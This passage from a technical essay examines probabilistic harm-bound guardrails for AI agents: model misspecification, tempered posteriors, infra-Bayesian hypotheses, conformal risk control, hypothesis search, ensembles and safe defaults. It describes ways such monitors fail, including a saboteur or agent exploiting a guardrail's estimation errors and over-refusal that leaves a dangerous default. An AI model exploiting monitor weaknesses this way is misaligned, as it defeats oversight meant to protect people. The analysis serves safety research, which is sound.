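The posterior does not always concentrate on the closest hypothesis in a reasonable time. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows this for linear regression, one of the most common statistical methods.

The task is to predict a number Y from up to 50 other numbers. In truth, Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus random noise. The analyst considers 51 models. One uses none of the inputs, the next uses only the first, the next uses the first two, and so on up to all 50. All the models assume the noise has the same variance everywhere.

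In the first experiment, this is correct, and the variance is 1/40. In the second, a fair coin toss decides the type of each data point. One type has noise with a variance of 1/20. The other has no noise, and its Y and inputs are all zero. The average variance is still 1/40, and the model with four inputs still contains the best available hypothesis, which predicts the average value of Y exactly. The noiseless points lie exactly where that hypothesis predicts.

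Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian inference did very well in the first experiment and badly in the second, where the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs and the predictions were overconfident. According to Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), a longer report under the same title, the squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until about 100 observations. Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but it took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. This suggests that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, though the experiments cannot prove it.

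This happens because the posterior average can predict much better than every hypothesis that contributes to it, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*. The argument behind Solomonoff's bound only limits how much worse the average can do. Its total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis i by at most ln(1/P(i)), even if no hypothesis is true. Here, the complicated models agree at the noiseless points and disagree elsewhere, so their average is more confident at the noiseless points than elsewhere, which is impossible for a single model with constant variance.

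In one run, after about 90 observations, the average's total log loss was more than 30 nats lower than the best hypothesis's. A gap this large would have had a probability below e^-30 if the models and prior had been correct. By Bayes' rule, it also means that the posterior density of the best hypothesis had fallen to less than e^-30, or about 10^-13, of its prior density. A plausible set with any ordinary threshold would then exclude that hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen stress that the effect can occur with any prior weight below 1, so a low prior weight is not the cause.

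Misspecification strengthens the case for averaging over hypotheses if the aim is to predict observations. The limit on the average's total log loss still holds, while the cautious bound relies on individual hypotheses that may all be bad. But that limit allows a large error about one rare and harmful action.

### How the sequential bound degrades

A weaker form of the bound for sequential data still holds if some hypothesis in the class stays close to the truth. The following result is an elementary extension of Proposition 4.2 that Bengio and colleagues do not state.

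Let P*(D) be the probability that the true process gives to the data, and let s be a *stand-in*, a hypothesis in the class with a positive prior weight. Suppose the stand-in's log-likelihood never trails the truth's by more than c nats:

ln P*(D) − ln P(D | s) ≤ c at all times

It follows that P(D | s) is at least e^-c × P*(D), and Bayes' rule gives

P(s | D) = P(s) × P(D | s) / P(D) ≥ e^-c × P(s) × P*(D) / P(D)

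As in the original proof, the ratio P(D) / P*(D) starts at 1 and does not rise on average under the true process, whether or not the truth is in the class. By Ville's inequality, it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Therefore,

with probability at least 1 − δ, P(s | D) ≥ δ × e^-c × P(s) at all times

Any α below δ × e^-c × P(s) keeps the stand-in in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the stand-in is in the set, the cautious bound is at least as high as the stand-in's harm probability. If the stand-in is the truth, c is zero and this result is Proposition 4.2.

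This limits the true harm probability only if the stand-in does not underestimate it. If the stand-in underestimates an action's harm probability by 0.1, the true probability may exceed the cautious bound by 0.1. Even a stand-in with c = 0 can be wrong about an untried valve, because c measures only how well the stand-in predicts the data.

The other difficulty is that c usually grows. If the stand-in predicts each observation worse than the truth does by a fixed amount, however small, its total deficit grows without limit. An error of 0.01 nats per observation is about what results from giving a fair coin a 57 percent chance of heads. The table assumes this error, a prior weight of 0.001 for the stand-in and δ = 0.05. The last column shows how many bits longer a false disaster clause can be and remain in the plausible set, compared with c = 0.

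| Observations | Average deficit c | α must be below | Extra clause length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 × 10^-5 | 1 bit |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 × 10^-9 | 14 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 × 10^-48 | 144 bits |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^-439 | 1,443 bits |

If a developer fixes α at 10^-9, the guarantee covers only about 1,100 observations. Lowering α as data accumulate extends the guarantee but eventually makes the guardrail block almost everything.

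The stand-in may do much better than this worst case, because its posterior depends on how well it predicts relative to the other hypotheses in the class, not relative to the truth. In the coin example, both hypotheses lose 0.22 nats per toss relative to the truth, so c is about 2,200 after 10,000 tosses. But the logarithm of their posterior ratio is typically only about 140, because most of the loss is common to both and cancels in the ratio. If one hypothesis fits clearly better than every mixture of the others, its posterior may never fall far. The regression experiment shows why a developer cannot rely on this.

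Hypotheses that learn can keep c small. Suppose a coin has an unknown, unchanging bias, and a single hypothesis gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. Its deficit never exceeds ln(n + 1), which is 13.8 nats after a million tosses. The class therefore needs to contain the right form of model, but not the exact bias. If the bias changed with the weather and no hypothesis took the weather into account, the deficit would again grow steadily.

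### Can a class be broad enough?

The most direct remedy is to use a broader class, such as Cohen and Hutter's class of world models that computer programs can approximate. The objection is that the world contains the AI system itself and others like it.

Suppose a saboteur has a copy of the guardrail and causes an accident exactly when the guardrail's harm estimate is below 0.1. If the guardrail computes exact posteriors over all programs, no program can reproduce its calculations, so no program describes the saboteur and the truth is outside the class. If the guardrail is an ordinary program, the class of all programs can include one that describes the saboteur, but the guardrail can only approximate the posteriors that the theorems require, because it cannot fully simulate a world that already contains the result of its own unfinished calculation.

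No estimate can be accurate in this example, because the true probability is 1 if the estimate is below 0.1 and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 0.1 or more is a valid upper bound, so a sufficiently cautious guardrail would be safe here, but the theorems don't guarantee that a guardrail will be cautious enough.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) generalize the objection in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, arguing that realizability works only if the learner can represent more than its environment contains, and fails if the environment includes equal or stronger agents. In their example, two players of a known game each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may not be a member itself. If it isn't, and both players use such strategies, at least one of them faces an opponent outside the class. The *grain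 of truth problem* is to find a natural, general class that contains its own learners, and Kosoy and Pathak describe it as still open despite some progress.

Guardrails can face this problem because the agent proposing the actions may be more capable than the guardrail. Limited reasoning causes difficulties even when no other agent is involved. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of sound mathematical theories. A computable prior over computable distributions therefore contains no correct hypothesis.

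### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a *tempered posterior*, which raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior of i is proportional to P(i) × P(D | i)^η

With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0, the posterior stays equal to the prior. Their SafeBayes method uses the data to choose η. It compares the log loss that different values of η give when each prediction comes from one hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, instead of from the posterior average. Hypercompression cannot lower this loss, because each prediction uses only one hypothesis. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes was almost as good as standard Bayesian inference when the models were correct and far better when they were wrong.

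Tempering can also restore the lower bound on the closest hypothesis's posterior weight. Grünwald and van Ommen show that if η is small enough, the tempered posterior equals an ordinary posterior for an altered class in which the closest hypothesis takes the place of the truth. The argument behind Proposition 4.2 then shows that, for i.i.d. data, with probability at least 1 − δ, the closest hypothesis's tempered posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

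Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the hypotheses are again 0.8 and 0.2, with equal prior weights. The hypothesis 0.8 is closer to the truth, and with δ = 0.05 the floor on its posterior is 0.025. Under Bayes' rule, its posterior falls below the floor as soon as there have been three more tails than heads, and the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)^3, or about 30 percent. The largest η that restores the floor is about 0.29. With this η, the posterior doesn't fall below the floor until there have been ten more tails than heads, and the chance that this ever happens is about 1.7 percent.

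Tempering with η = 0.29 also makes false hypotheses take more than three times as long to leave the plausible set, which adds to overcaution. Nobody knows the right η in advance, and for the fair coin no value above zero is small enough. Grünwald and van Ommen confirm in their supplementary material that tempering cannot solve some misspecification problems. For harm, the most serious limit is that tempering protects the closest hypothesis, whatever it predicts about harm, so in the example with the unlisted flaw it would protect "worn".

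### Hypotheses that leave things open

Another approach is to make hypotheses less specific, so that they are more likely to be true. In *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory with Alex Appel, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is meant for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, when the truth is not in the class. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* motivates the theory by noting that there were few results for reinforcement learning without realizability. Even for a passive Bayesian observer, the best result it reports finding relied on assumptions about the environment's long-run behaviour.

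Suppose a hypothesis puts the weekly probability of a pump seal leaking between 0.01 and 0.03, without specifying what determines the exact value. It is true as long as the probability stays in that range, even if the value depends on the weather, the maintenance crew or another AI system. The cautious bound can be extended to such hypotheses by using the highest harm probability in the range, here 0.03. Wider ranges are more likely to be true but less useful, and a range from 0 to 1 is always true but always leads to refusal.

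Kosoy and Pathak study how an agent can learn if it judges each option by the worst distribution in such a set. In each round, the learner chooses an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees the outcome. The learner's *regret* is the amount by which its total reward falls short of what the true hypothesis guarantees for the best option. Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The result covers hypotheses that consist of linear equations about the average outcome. Several slight generalisations are NP-hard, so no polynomial algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

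The guarantee covers total reward, not each action. A simpler version of the algorithm first picks options about which it has no workable guess, and otherwise picks the one that looks best under optimistic guesses about the hypothesis. It is pessimistic only about what the adversary will do. Such a learner needs a separate safeguard if one bad choice can be fatal.

Updating is also more complicated. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent that pairs each distribution with an *offset*. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds the reward it would have received in them to the offset. This keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

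With Ellsberg's urn, where a third of the balls are red, the offset would stop the bettor from abandoning the plan to bet on "black or yellow" after learning that the ball isn't yellow. Let q be the unknown share of black balls. Both bets would have won on yellow, so the offset is the share of yellow balls, 2/3 − q. The value of betting on black is then q + 2/3 − q = 2/3 for every q, while the value of betting on red is 1/3 + 2/3 − q, which could be as low as 1/3, so the bettor keeps to the plan. But the offset is irrelevant to a limit on the risk of the next action, because that risk doesn't include harm that can no longer happen.

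Aryal and colleagues' agent had a lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in tests on simple decision problems when part of the uncertainty had no prior probabilities. If every set contains only one distribution, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

Hypotheses can also be partial by covering only some of the variables. Bengio and colleagues suggest that partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, might remove the need for one correct model of the whole world. They leave this as an open problem, but the simplest case follows from the proof of the sequential bound. Suppose every hypothesis predicts only the pressure in a tank, given everything recorded so far, and not the weather or the operators' behaviour. If the likelihoods include only these predictions, the floor still holds for any hypothesis that gives the right pressure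 probabilities at each step. Realizability then requires a correct model of the tank's pressure, not of the whole world. The harm must depend only on variables that the hypotheses predict, and every hypothesis must predict the same variables, because otherwise their likelihoods are not comparable.

### Guarantees without a true hypothesis

*Conformal risk control* needs no hypotheses. It takes any risk score, however unreliable, and uses labelled examples to decide which scores are low enough to allow. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that operate a mobile phone. A trained model gives each proposed tap or typed entry a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system carries out the action only if the score is at most a threshold t.

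To set t, they use n *calibration* actions whose harmfulness is already known. For a risk budget r, they choose the largest t for which

(number of harmful calibration actions with a score of at most t, plus 1) / (n + 1) ≤ r

With 999 calibration actions and a budget of 1 percent, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. This guarantees that the next proposed action has at most a 1 percent chance of being both harmful and carried out. The extra 1 in the formula covers the possibility that the new action is harmful. If the scores are poor, the threshold has to be low and the system refuses more, but the guarantee still holds.

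The method assumes *exchangeability* rather than a true hypothesis, which means that the calibration actions and the new one must be equally likely in any order. I.i.d. data are exchangeable, but an agent's log usually isn't, because each screen depends on the previous tap and apps change over time. Feng and colleagues therefore keep parts of the same task together when they split the data, and they give more weight to calibration examples from apps that are common in deployment. The weighting helps if only the mix of apps has changed, but it doesn't cover a type of attack that is absent from the calibration data. Overman and Bayati's method adjusts caution after each loss and does not need exchangeability.

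The guarantee of conformal risk control is also an average, taken over all proposals, including those the system refuses. A budget of 1 percent therefore means that, on average, at most 1 percent of proposals lead to harmful actions. Feng and colleagues instead describe it as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, which would be a stronger guarantee. If the system carries out only a fifth of the proposals, up to 5 percent of the actions it carries out could be harmful. The budget also allows some actions that are certain to cause harm. If one proposal in 200 is a payment to a fraudster and always gets a low score, the system can make every such payment and stay within a budget of 1 percent.

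For catastrophic harm, the number of examples needed becomes a problem. Even if no calibration action is harmful, the fraction in the formula is 1/(n + 1), so a budget of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labelled actions. With fewer, no threshold qualifies and the system has to refuse every action.

The two approaches can be combined, because conformal risk control works with any score, including the cautious bound. A guardrail could allow an action only if its cautious bound is below both the refusal threshold C and a calibrated threshold t. If the class contains the truth, each allowed action has a harm probability of at most C, except with probability δ. If the data are exchangeable, the limit on average harm holds even when the class does not contain the truth.

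## Finding the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

The harm bounds take a maximum over hypotheses, and the examples so far have had few enough hypotheses to check one by one. A realistic class is far too large for that, so a guardrail has to search for the hypothesis that sets the bound. For the largest-product rule, it looks for the hypothesis i that maximises

log P(i) + log P(D | i) + log P(H = 1 | x, i, D)

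The first two terms sum to the log posterior plus log P(D). Since log P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, the search doesn't need to add up the weights of the whole class. In the warehouse example, without that constant, the explosive hypothesis scores −3.0 and the other two each score −5.1.

Only the third term depends on the action, but it can change which hypothesis is most pessimistic, so the guardrail has to repeat the search for each proposed action. If the agent next proposes to open a container without a mask, the search may select the irritant hypothesis.

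For the sequential bound, the first two terms only determine which hypotheses belong to the plausible set, and the search maximises the third term over that set. The set is the same for every action, so if it were small, a system could list its members once and reuse the list. But at the threshold calculated earlier for a true hypothesis of 100 bits, the set could have as many as 10^32 members.

### Why missed hypotheses are dangerous

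A search that examines only part of the plausible set returns the highest harm probability in that part, which cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. Omitting hypotheses therefore either leaves the bound unchanged or makes it too low. In the warehouse example, the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.02 if the search misses the explosive hypothesis.

An average over hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior can be too high or too low. Twenty draws from the warehouse posterior include the explosive hypothesis twice on average, which gives an estimate of 0.062. If it comes up four times, the estimate is about 0.11, and if it never comes up, the estimate is about 0.013. These errors tend to cancel over many queries.

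In his post on a cautious scientist AI, Bengio distinguishes three errors in an approximate posterior: it may miss plausible hypotheses, include implausible ones, or give the right hypotheses slightly wrong probabilities. He considers the first the most serious. An implausible hypothesis may lead the guardrail to reject a harmless action, but the guardrail still takes the true hypothesis into account.

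The simplest search draws hypotheses from the posterior and keeps the most pessimistic one. If a hypothesis has posterior p, the probability that n draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For p = 10^-6, this falls to 1 percent only after about 4.6 million draws. If the missed hypothesis predicts certain harm, leaving it out lowers the average by only one millionth, but it can lower the cautious bound from 1 to almost 0. With α at 8 × 10^-33, a hypothesis at the edge of the plausible set would take about 6 × 10^32 draws to find with 99 percent probability. At a billion draws per second, that is more than a million times the age of the universe.

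### Starting from the accident

Bengio's main remedy is to sample hypotheses from the posterior *given that harm occurs*:

P(i | H = 1, x, D) = P(i | D) × P(H = 1 | x, i, D) / P(H = 1 | x, D)

This method samples each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability times its harm probability. In the warehouse example, the products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.05, so the explosive hypothesis rises from 10 percent of the samples to 81 percent. The largest-product rule selects the most probable hypothesis under this distribution. Bengio compares the process to how a plausible disaster sometimes comes to mind and makes a person hesitate before acting.

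The reduction in samples depends on how much harm the other hypotheses predict. The table shows how many harm-weighted samples are needed for a 99 percent chance of finding a hypothesis that has a posterior of 10^-6 and predicts harm with certainty.

| Posterior average harm of the action | Hypothesis's share of the samples | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 460,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 46,000 |
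| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 458 |

The method works best for actions that look safe on average, which are also the ones where a missed danger matters most. Ordinary risks can still take up most of the samples and leave few for an exotic one. For example, if opening the valve in the chemical plant has an ordinary risk of 0.001, finding a false twin with a posterior of 2^-50 takes about five trillion harm-weighted samples.

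Sampling hypotheses under which the action leads to harm is the hard part. An efficient sampler has to start from the harmful outcome and construct hypotheses that would explain it. It saves no computation to draw hypotheses from the posterior, simulate the action under each one and keep only those that lead to harm, because the dangerous hypothesis still has to appear among the original draws.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, built a search of this kind for neural networks. For each new input, they look for networks that fit the training data about as well as a reference network but make a very different prediction. They argue that ordinary training misses many such networks because it first learns the input features most strongly correlated with the answer, so separately trained networks rely on the same features.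 In one illustration, two standard methods never found a network that assigned a test point to a certain class, although networks that did so could explain the data well.

They also bound the error of a sampled average. Suppose we replace their measure of disagreement with harm, and each hypothesis's posterior probability times its harm probability is at most c times the probability of sampling it. With N samples, the expected squared error is then at most 4c²/N. In the warehouse, c is 0.5 for ordinary posterior samples and 0.062 for harm-weighted ones, so the bound is 65 times lower with harm weighting. But the theorem covers only averages and doesn't guarantee that the samples include the worst hypothesis.

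If the exact harm probability takes too long to calculate, a search can use a danger score that is faster to compute. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), which looks for failures in safety-critical systems, proves that favouring high scores makes failures more frequent only if failures tend to score higher than non-failures. Suppose one sample in a thousand is a failure. If the score gives failures 100 times the weight of other samples on average, failures make up about 9 percent of the samples. If it gives them half the weight, they make up about one in two thousand, which is worse than random sampling.

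### Four kinds of sampler

*Low-temperature sampling* raises each product to the power 1/T, with T below 1. At T = 0.5, the explosive hypothesis makes up 97 percent of the samples instead of 81. A search that starts at a low temperature may settle on the first fairly good hypothesis, so *annealing* starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. Bengio and colleagues suggest annealing for the run-time search and note that optimisation researchers have used it for decades.

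*Markov chain Monte Carlo* moves from one hypothesis to another by proposing small changes. It always accepts a move to a hypothesis with a larger product, and accepts any other move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one. In the warehouse, it would always accept a move from inert to explosive but accept the reverse move only 12 percent of the time. In a large class, the chain may stay near one group of hypotheses for a long time. A disaster twin may differ from the truth by only one clause, but if that clause is 20 bits long, a random edit has about a one in a million chance of producing it.

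*Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps many hypotheses and processes the data in stages. After each stage, it copies the hypotheses that explain the data well and drops the rest. A dangerous hypothesis that fits the early data badly may disappear before the evidence for it arrives.

A *trained sampler* is a neural network that learns to generate hypotheses in roughly the right proportions. Training takes a lot of compute, but the network then works quickly for each new action. Bengio and colleagues think this approach, assisted by Markov chains, is the most plausible route to a practical guardrail.

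Training corrects harmless errors more easily than dangerous ones. If the sampler generates an implausible hypothesis, the system can check it against the data and lower its probability. But if the sampler gives a plausible hypothesis almost no probability, it almost never generates that hypothesis, so the mistake goes undetected. Bengio therefore recommends drawing some training hypotheses from a second, more exploratory generator. He also wants the system to consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it misses only theories that humans have missed too. In a talk for Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, he asked whether training could also create loopholes that make harm estimates too optimistic.

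### Deciding which hypotheses are plausible

Bengio and colleagues warn that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. A Markov chain can approximate the posterior by comparing two hypotheses at a time, using only the ratio of their weights. To test whether a hypothesis belongs in the plausible set, the system must compare its weight with the total weight of all the hypotheses ranked above it, so it has to find all of those too.

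If the search misses some hypotheses, the total is too small and the hypothesis being tested passes as plausible too easily. This error makes the risk estimate more cautious, but that does not help if the search never generates the dangerous hypothesis.

The test is also very sensitive to errors in a hypothesis's posterior near the threshold α. There, a 10 percent error can decide whether the hypothesis is in the set, and so whether the warehouse bound is 0.5 or 0.02. The same error would change how often a sampler draws the hypothesis by only 10 percent. If the hypotheses are explicit programs, the system may be able to calculate their posteriors exactly. If it can only estimate them by sampling, it needs to draw a hypothesis about 100 times to estimate its posterior to within about 10 percent. For a posterior of 10^-6, that takes about 100 million samples.

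Another approach is to prove that no dangerous hypothesis is missing. A *branch-and-bound* search divides the class into groups and calculates, for each group, an upper bound on the product of posterior and harm probability. It discards groups whose bound is low enough and divides the others further. If it runs out of time, the highest remaining bound is still a valid upper bound on the product, so stopping early makes the guardrail too cautious instead of too lenient. Bengio's post describes a neural network that would construct such a proof, an idea from his collaborator David Dalrymple. Finding bounds low enough to be useful is difficult. It is easy to bound the combined prior weight of all programs that begin the same way, but any of them might explain the data far better than the hypotheses found so far.

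### Short accounts of what could go wrong

A complete hypothesis about the world may be too large to generate for every action, so the partial explanations that Bengio and colleagues suggest would also save computation. For the valve, a partial explanation might be just that the pressure is above the limit and the relief pipe is blocked.

The LawZero design includes a component that works this way. For each query, its *Explainer* proposes a small set of relevant statements, and the predictor judges how likely each is to be true. The system then averages the answer over several such sets. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

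Taking a maximum over stories can understate the risk in a way that taking an average does not, because each story's harm probability is itself an average over many complete hypotheses. In the warehouse, the story "the chemicals are not inert" has a probability of 0.4 and a harm probability of (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.14. A guardrail that considered only this story and its opposite would report 0.14, although the risk is 0.5 if the chemicals are explosive. The sequential theorem does not prevent this, because it only helps keep the true story in the plausible set. A true story is at least as probable as the true hypothesis it contains, so it easily stays in the set, but it may still understate the harm. Stories therefore have to be detailed enough to separate the dangerous cases from the mild ones, and each added detail gives the search more possibilities to cover.

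### Ensembles as a crude plausible set

A method that takes much less computation is to train several neural networks, called an *ensemble*, on the same data from different random starting points and use their highest harm estimate. Even if the networks were independent draws from the posterior, an ensemble of ten would include a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.1 only 65 percent of the time.

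Real ensembles are less varied than that. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, point out that ordinary members cluster around the best-fitting model. They want the members to spread across the set of all models whose likelihood is at least α times the highest, the same test that Epstein and Schneider used. To do this, they initialize each member to assign almost all its probability to a particular answer, and stop its training at a different likelihood.

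Löhr and colleagues tested the method on data where many people had labelled each item, which gave a true distribution of answers for comparison. Their ensembles could reach high coverage, meaning that the range of predictions often contained the true distribution, while an existing method with an adjustable threshold reached only low coverage. But a wide range is less informative. They also measured how well disagreement among networks trained on ordinary photographs identified pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. The score, for which 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.95 at α = 1 to 0.58 at α = 0.2, because with a low α the networks also disagree about familiar pictures. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) applies the same likelihood test to decisions.

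*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) adjusts one trained model instead of training an ensemble. It adds a constant to each class's score, shifting the model's probabilities as far as possible while keeping the likelihood of the training data above α times its original value. Finding the highest probability this allows is a convex problem, so a standard solver cannot stop at a maximum that is only local. The method is orders of magnitude faster than training an ensemble and works with large pretrained models.

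The drawback of applying the same shift to every input is that the class of hypotheses is very narrow. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 recorded actions a harm probability of 0.01, and 100 of them caused harm. With α = 0.001, the largest allowed shift raises that probability to about 0.014. If the model also gives an untried action a probability of 0.01, the upper limit for that action is also about 0.014, even if the records contain no evidence about it. No shift can represent the hypothesis that only this action is dangerous.

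*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) separates the errors that disagreement can reveal from those that all ensemble members share. It reports that making the models ten times larger reduces disagreement by roughly 17 to 37 percent. Shared errors shrink faster, so ensembles of larger models reveal a larger proportion of the remaining error. Taking the maximum across the ensemble still misses the shared errors. If every network gives the valve a harm probability of 0.01 because none has learned how pressure affects it, the maximum is also 0.01.

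Sharing training between models to save compute makes this worse, because the models then disagree less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63 percent less than independently trained ones. Training only small add-on modules for one shared model, instead of continuing to train all its weights from the same point, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Penalizing agreement increased disagreement, but mainly by making the individual models worse.

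Other recent results are also mixed. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, apparently the larger part, but not the part due to which data the developers happened to collect. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that the members' predictions stayed similar even when the inputs changed and the errors grew. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that a design that saves computation by sharing most weights between members behaved much like one network. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that full ensembles remain the benchmark and that methods requiring less computation miss the differences between separate solutions. Ensembles are therefore a reasonable way to detect some dangers, but a low maximum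 risk estimate across an ensemble is weak evidence that an action is safe.

### Epistemic caution and safety margins

Even after a thorough search, the harm estimates come from a trained model and contain errors. The LawZero paper defines a standard for such errors. Let Q be the predictor's estimate for a query, P the exact posterior average and ρ a number between 0 and 1. The predictor fails on the query if

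Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ

or, at the other extreme, if Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.1, it fails if it puts the risk below 0.05 when the exact posterior average is above 0.1. A predictor has *epistemic caution* if, for every ρ, the share of deployment queries on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

Bengio and colleagues prove this property in a few lines. Every failure involves an error larger than ρ/2, and they assume that errors of any fixed size become rare with enough training. The proof depends mainly on that assumption, and they leave calculating how much training is enough to later work.

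When a decision depends on a threshold, a safety margin can account for the predictor's error. If the predictor's estimate Q is within ε of the posterior average, a guardrail can keep that average below the refusal threshold C by allowing an action only when Q is below C − ε. With C = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it allows actions with estimates below 0.04. With C = 0.001 and the same ε, C − ε is negative, so the guardrail refuses every action. A limit on catastrophic risk therefore requires a predictor whose error is smaller than the limit.

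The cautious bound would need to correct for errors in the guardrail's estimates. If the guardrail may underestimate the harm under each hypothesis by ε, it has to add ε to the maximum. If it may underestimate posteriors by a factor of 1,000, it has to divide α by 1,000 to be sure of keeping the true hypothesis, but the lower α also admits false disaster clauses about 10 bits longer. Neither correction helps with a hypothesis that the search never generates.

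The LawZero guarantee also applies to the whole distribution of queries, not to each query. If the error exceeds the margin on one query in 10,000, a guardrail that answers a million queries will make about 100 such errors, and they could all concern the most dangerous actions. A new task or agent changes the distribution, and an agent that exploits the estimator's errors can make rare queries common.

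Finally, the standard compares the predictor with the posterior average rather than the true harm probability, so even a predictor with no error by this standard would have let the agent cause the explosion in the earlier chemical plant example.

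## Using the bound to allow or refuse an action

A guardrail uses a harm estimate to decide whether to allow or refuse an action. Suppose the two poorly labelled chemicals have been delivered to the warehouse, and the agent proposes to store them in the same room. The guardrail receives the context x, which is the proposed action and all the records so far. It updates the posteriors and forms the plausible set, which again contains all three hypotheses about the chemicals. The highest harm probability under any of these hypotheses is 0.5. The guardrail refuses the action because this exceeds the refusal threshold C, here 0.1.

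The agent can then propose something else, such as putting the chemicals in separate rooms. If the cautious bound for that is 0.01, the guardrail allows it, and the outcome becomes part of the data for the next decision. If no proposal passes, the system takes a *default* action without comparing its risk with C. In the simulations in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper, the episode ends when the guardrail rejects every action, but a real warehouse keeps running, so doing nothing also has consequences.

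### When refusing is dangerous

Suppose the second room is full, so the agent can only store the chemicals together or leave them outside, which is the default. On a cool day, leaving them outside is harmless. On a hot day, the harm probabilities are as follows.

| Option | Inert | Irritant | Explosive | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store together | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave outside | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

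Both bounds exceed C. The guardrail refuses the proposal, so the chemicals stay in the sun, where the risk may be three times the limit. The harm bound does not prevent this, because the guardrail never compares the default with C. Designers therefore have to establish separately that the default is safe wherever the guardrail might use it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car speeding toward an obstacle, where an AI that refuses to steer can cause the crash.

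If every option is risky, the guardrail can compare each one with the least risky. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their guardrail, which they call a shield, allows an action if r times its harm probability is no higher than the lowest harm probability of any available action, where r is between 0 and 1. If we apply this rule to the cautious bounds on the hot day with r = 0.8, the limit is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the shield blocks storing the chemicals together. With r = 0.5, the limit is 0.6, and the shield allows both options.

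A relative rule always allows at least one action, but it may allow actions that are too risky. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed threshold as long as some action meets it, and otherwise allows only actions whose risk is close to that of the safest action. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar fallback with worst-case probabilities over a set of models. These probabilities resemble the cautious bound.

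Comparing two cautious bounds can be misleading, because each may come from a different hypothesis. The guardrail could instead calculate how much the proposal increases the probability of harm over the default under each plausible hypothesis, and take the largest increase. If the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, the true increase cannot be larger than this. On the hot day, storing the chemicals together adds 0.009, 0 and 0.2 to the probability of harm under the three hypotheses, so the largest increase is 0.2. Moving them into the shade might reduce the risk under all three. The guardrail could then allow the move even if the cautious bound for the move were 0.2, twice the usual limit.

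Neither comparison helps if the class of world models is very large. Such a class contains false models that match the true one on everything observed so far. In some of them an untried action causes a disaster, and in others failing to take that action does. If the plausible set includes both kinds, the cautious bound is 1 for both the proposal and the default, so designers have to choose the default on other grounds.

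### Keeping a safe way out

An action that causes no harm itself can make the default unsafe. For example, if a car accelerates towards a bend, braking may no longer prevent a crash. The harm variable H should therefore include any later harm that would happen if the system used the default from then on. *RECREG* (2026) follows this rule by allowing an action only if a backup policy would still be safe after it.

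Pandya and colleagues showed in a driving simulation that the timing of an intervention matters. One of their monitors checked only whether the next action would cause a failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 82 percent of runs when it drove the whole way. The combination was not much more successful than the unguarded agent, because the monitor intervened too late for the car to recover. The most successful guardrail used a monitor and recovery policy trained together. The one-step monitor had the lowest failure rate when used without a recovery policy, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it blocked an action, before the car could crash.

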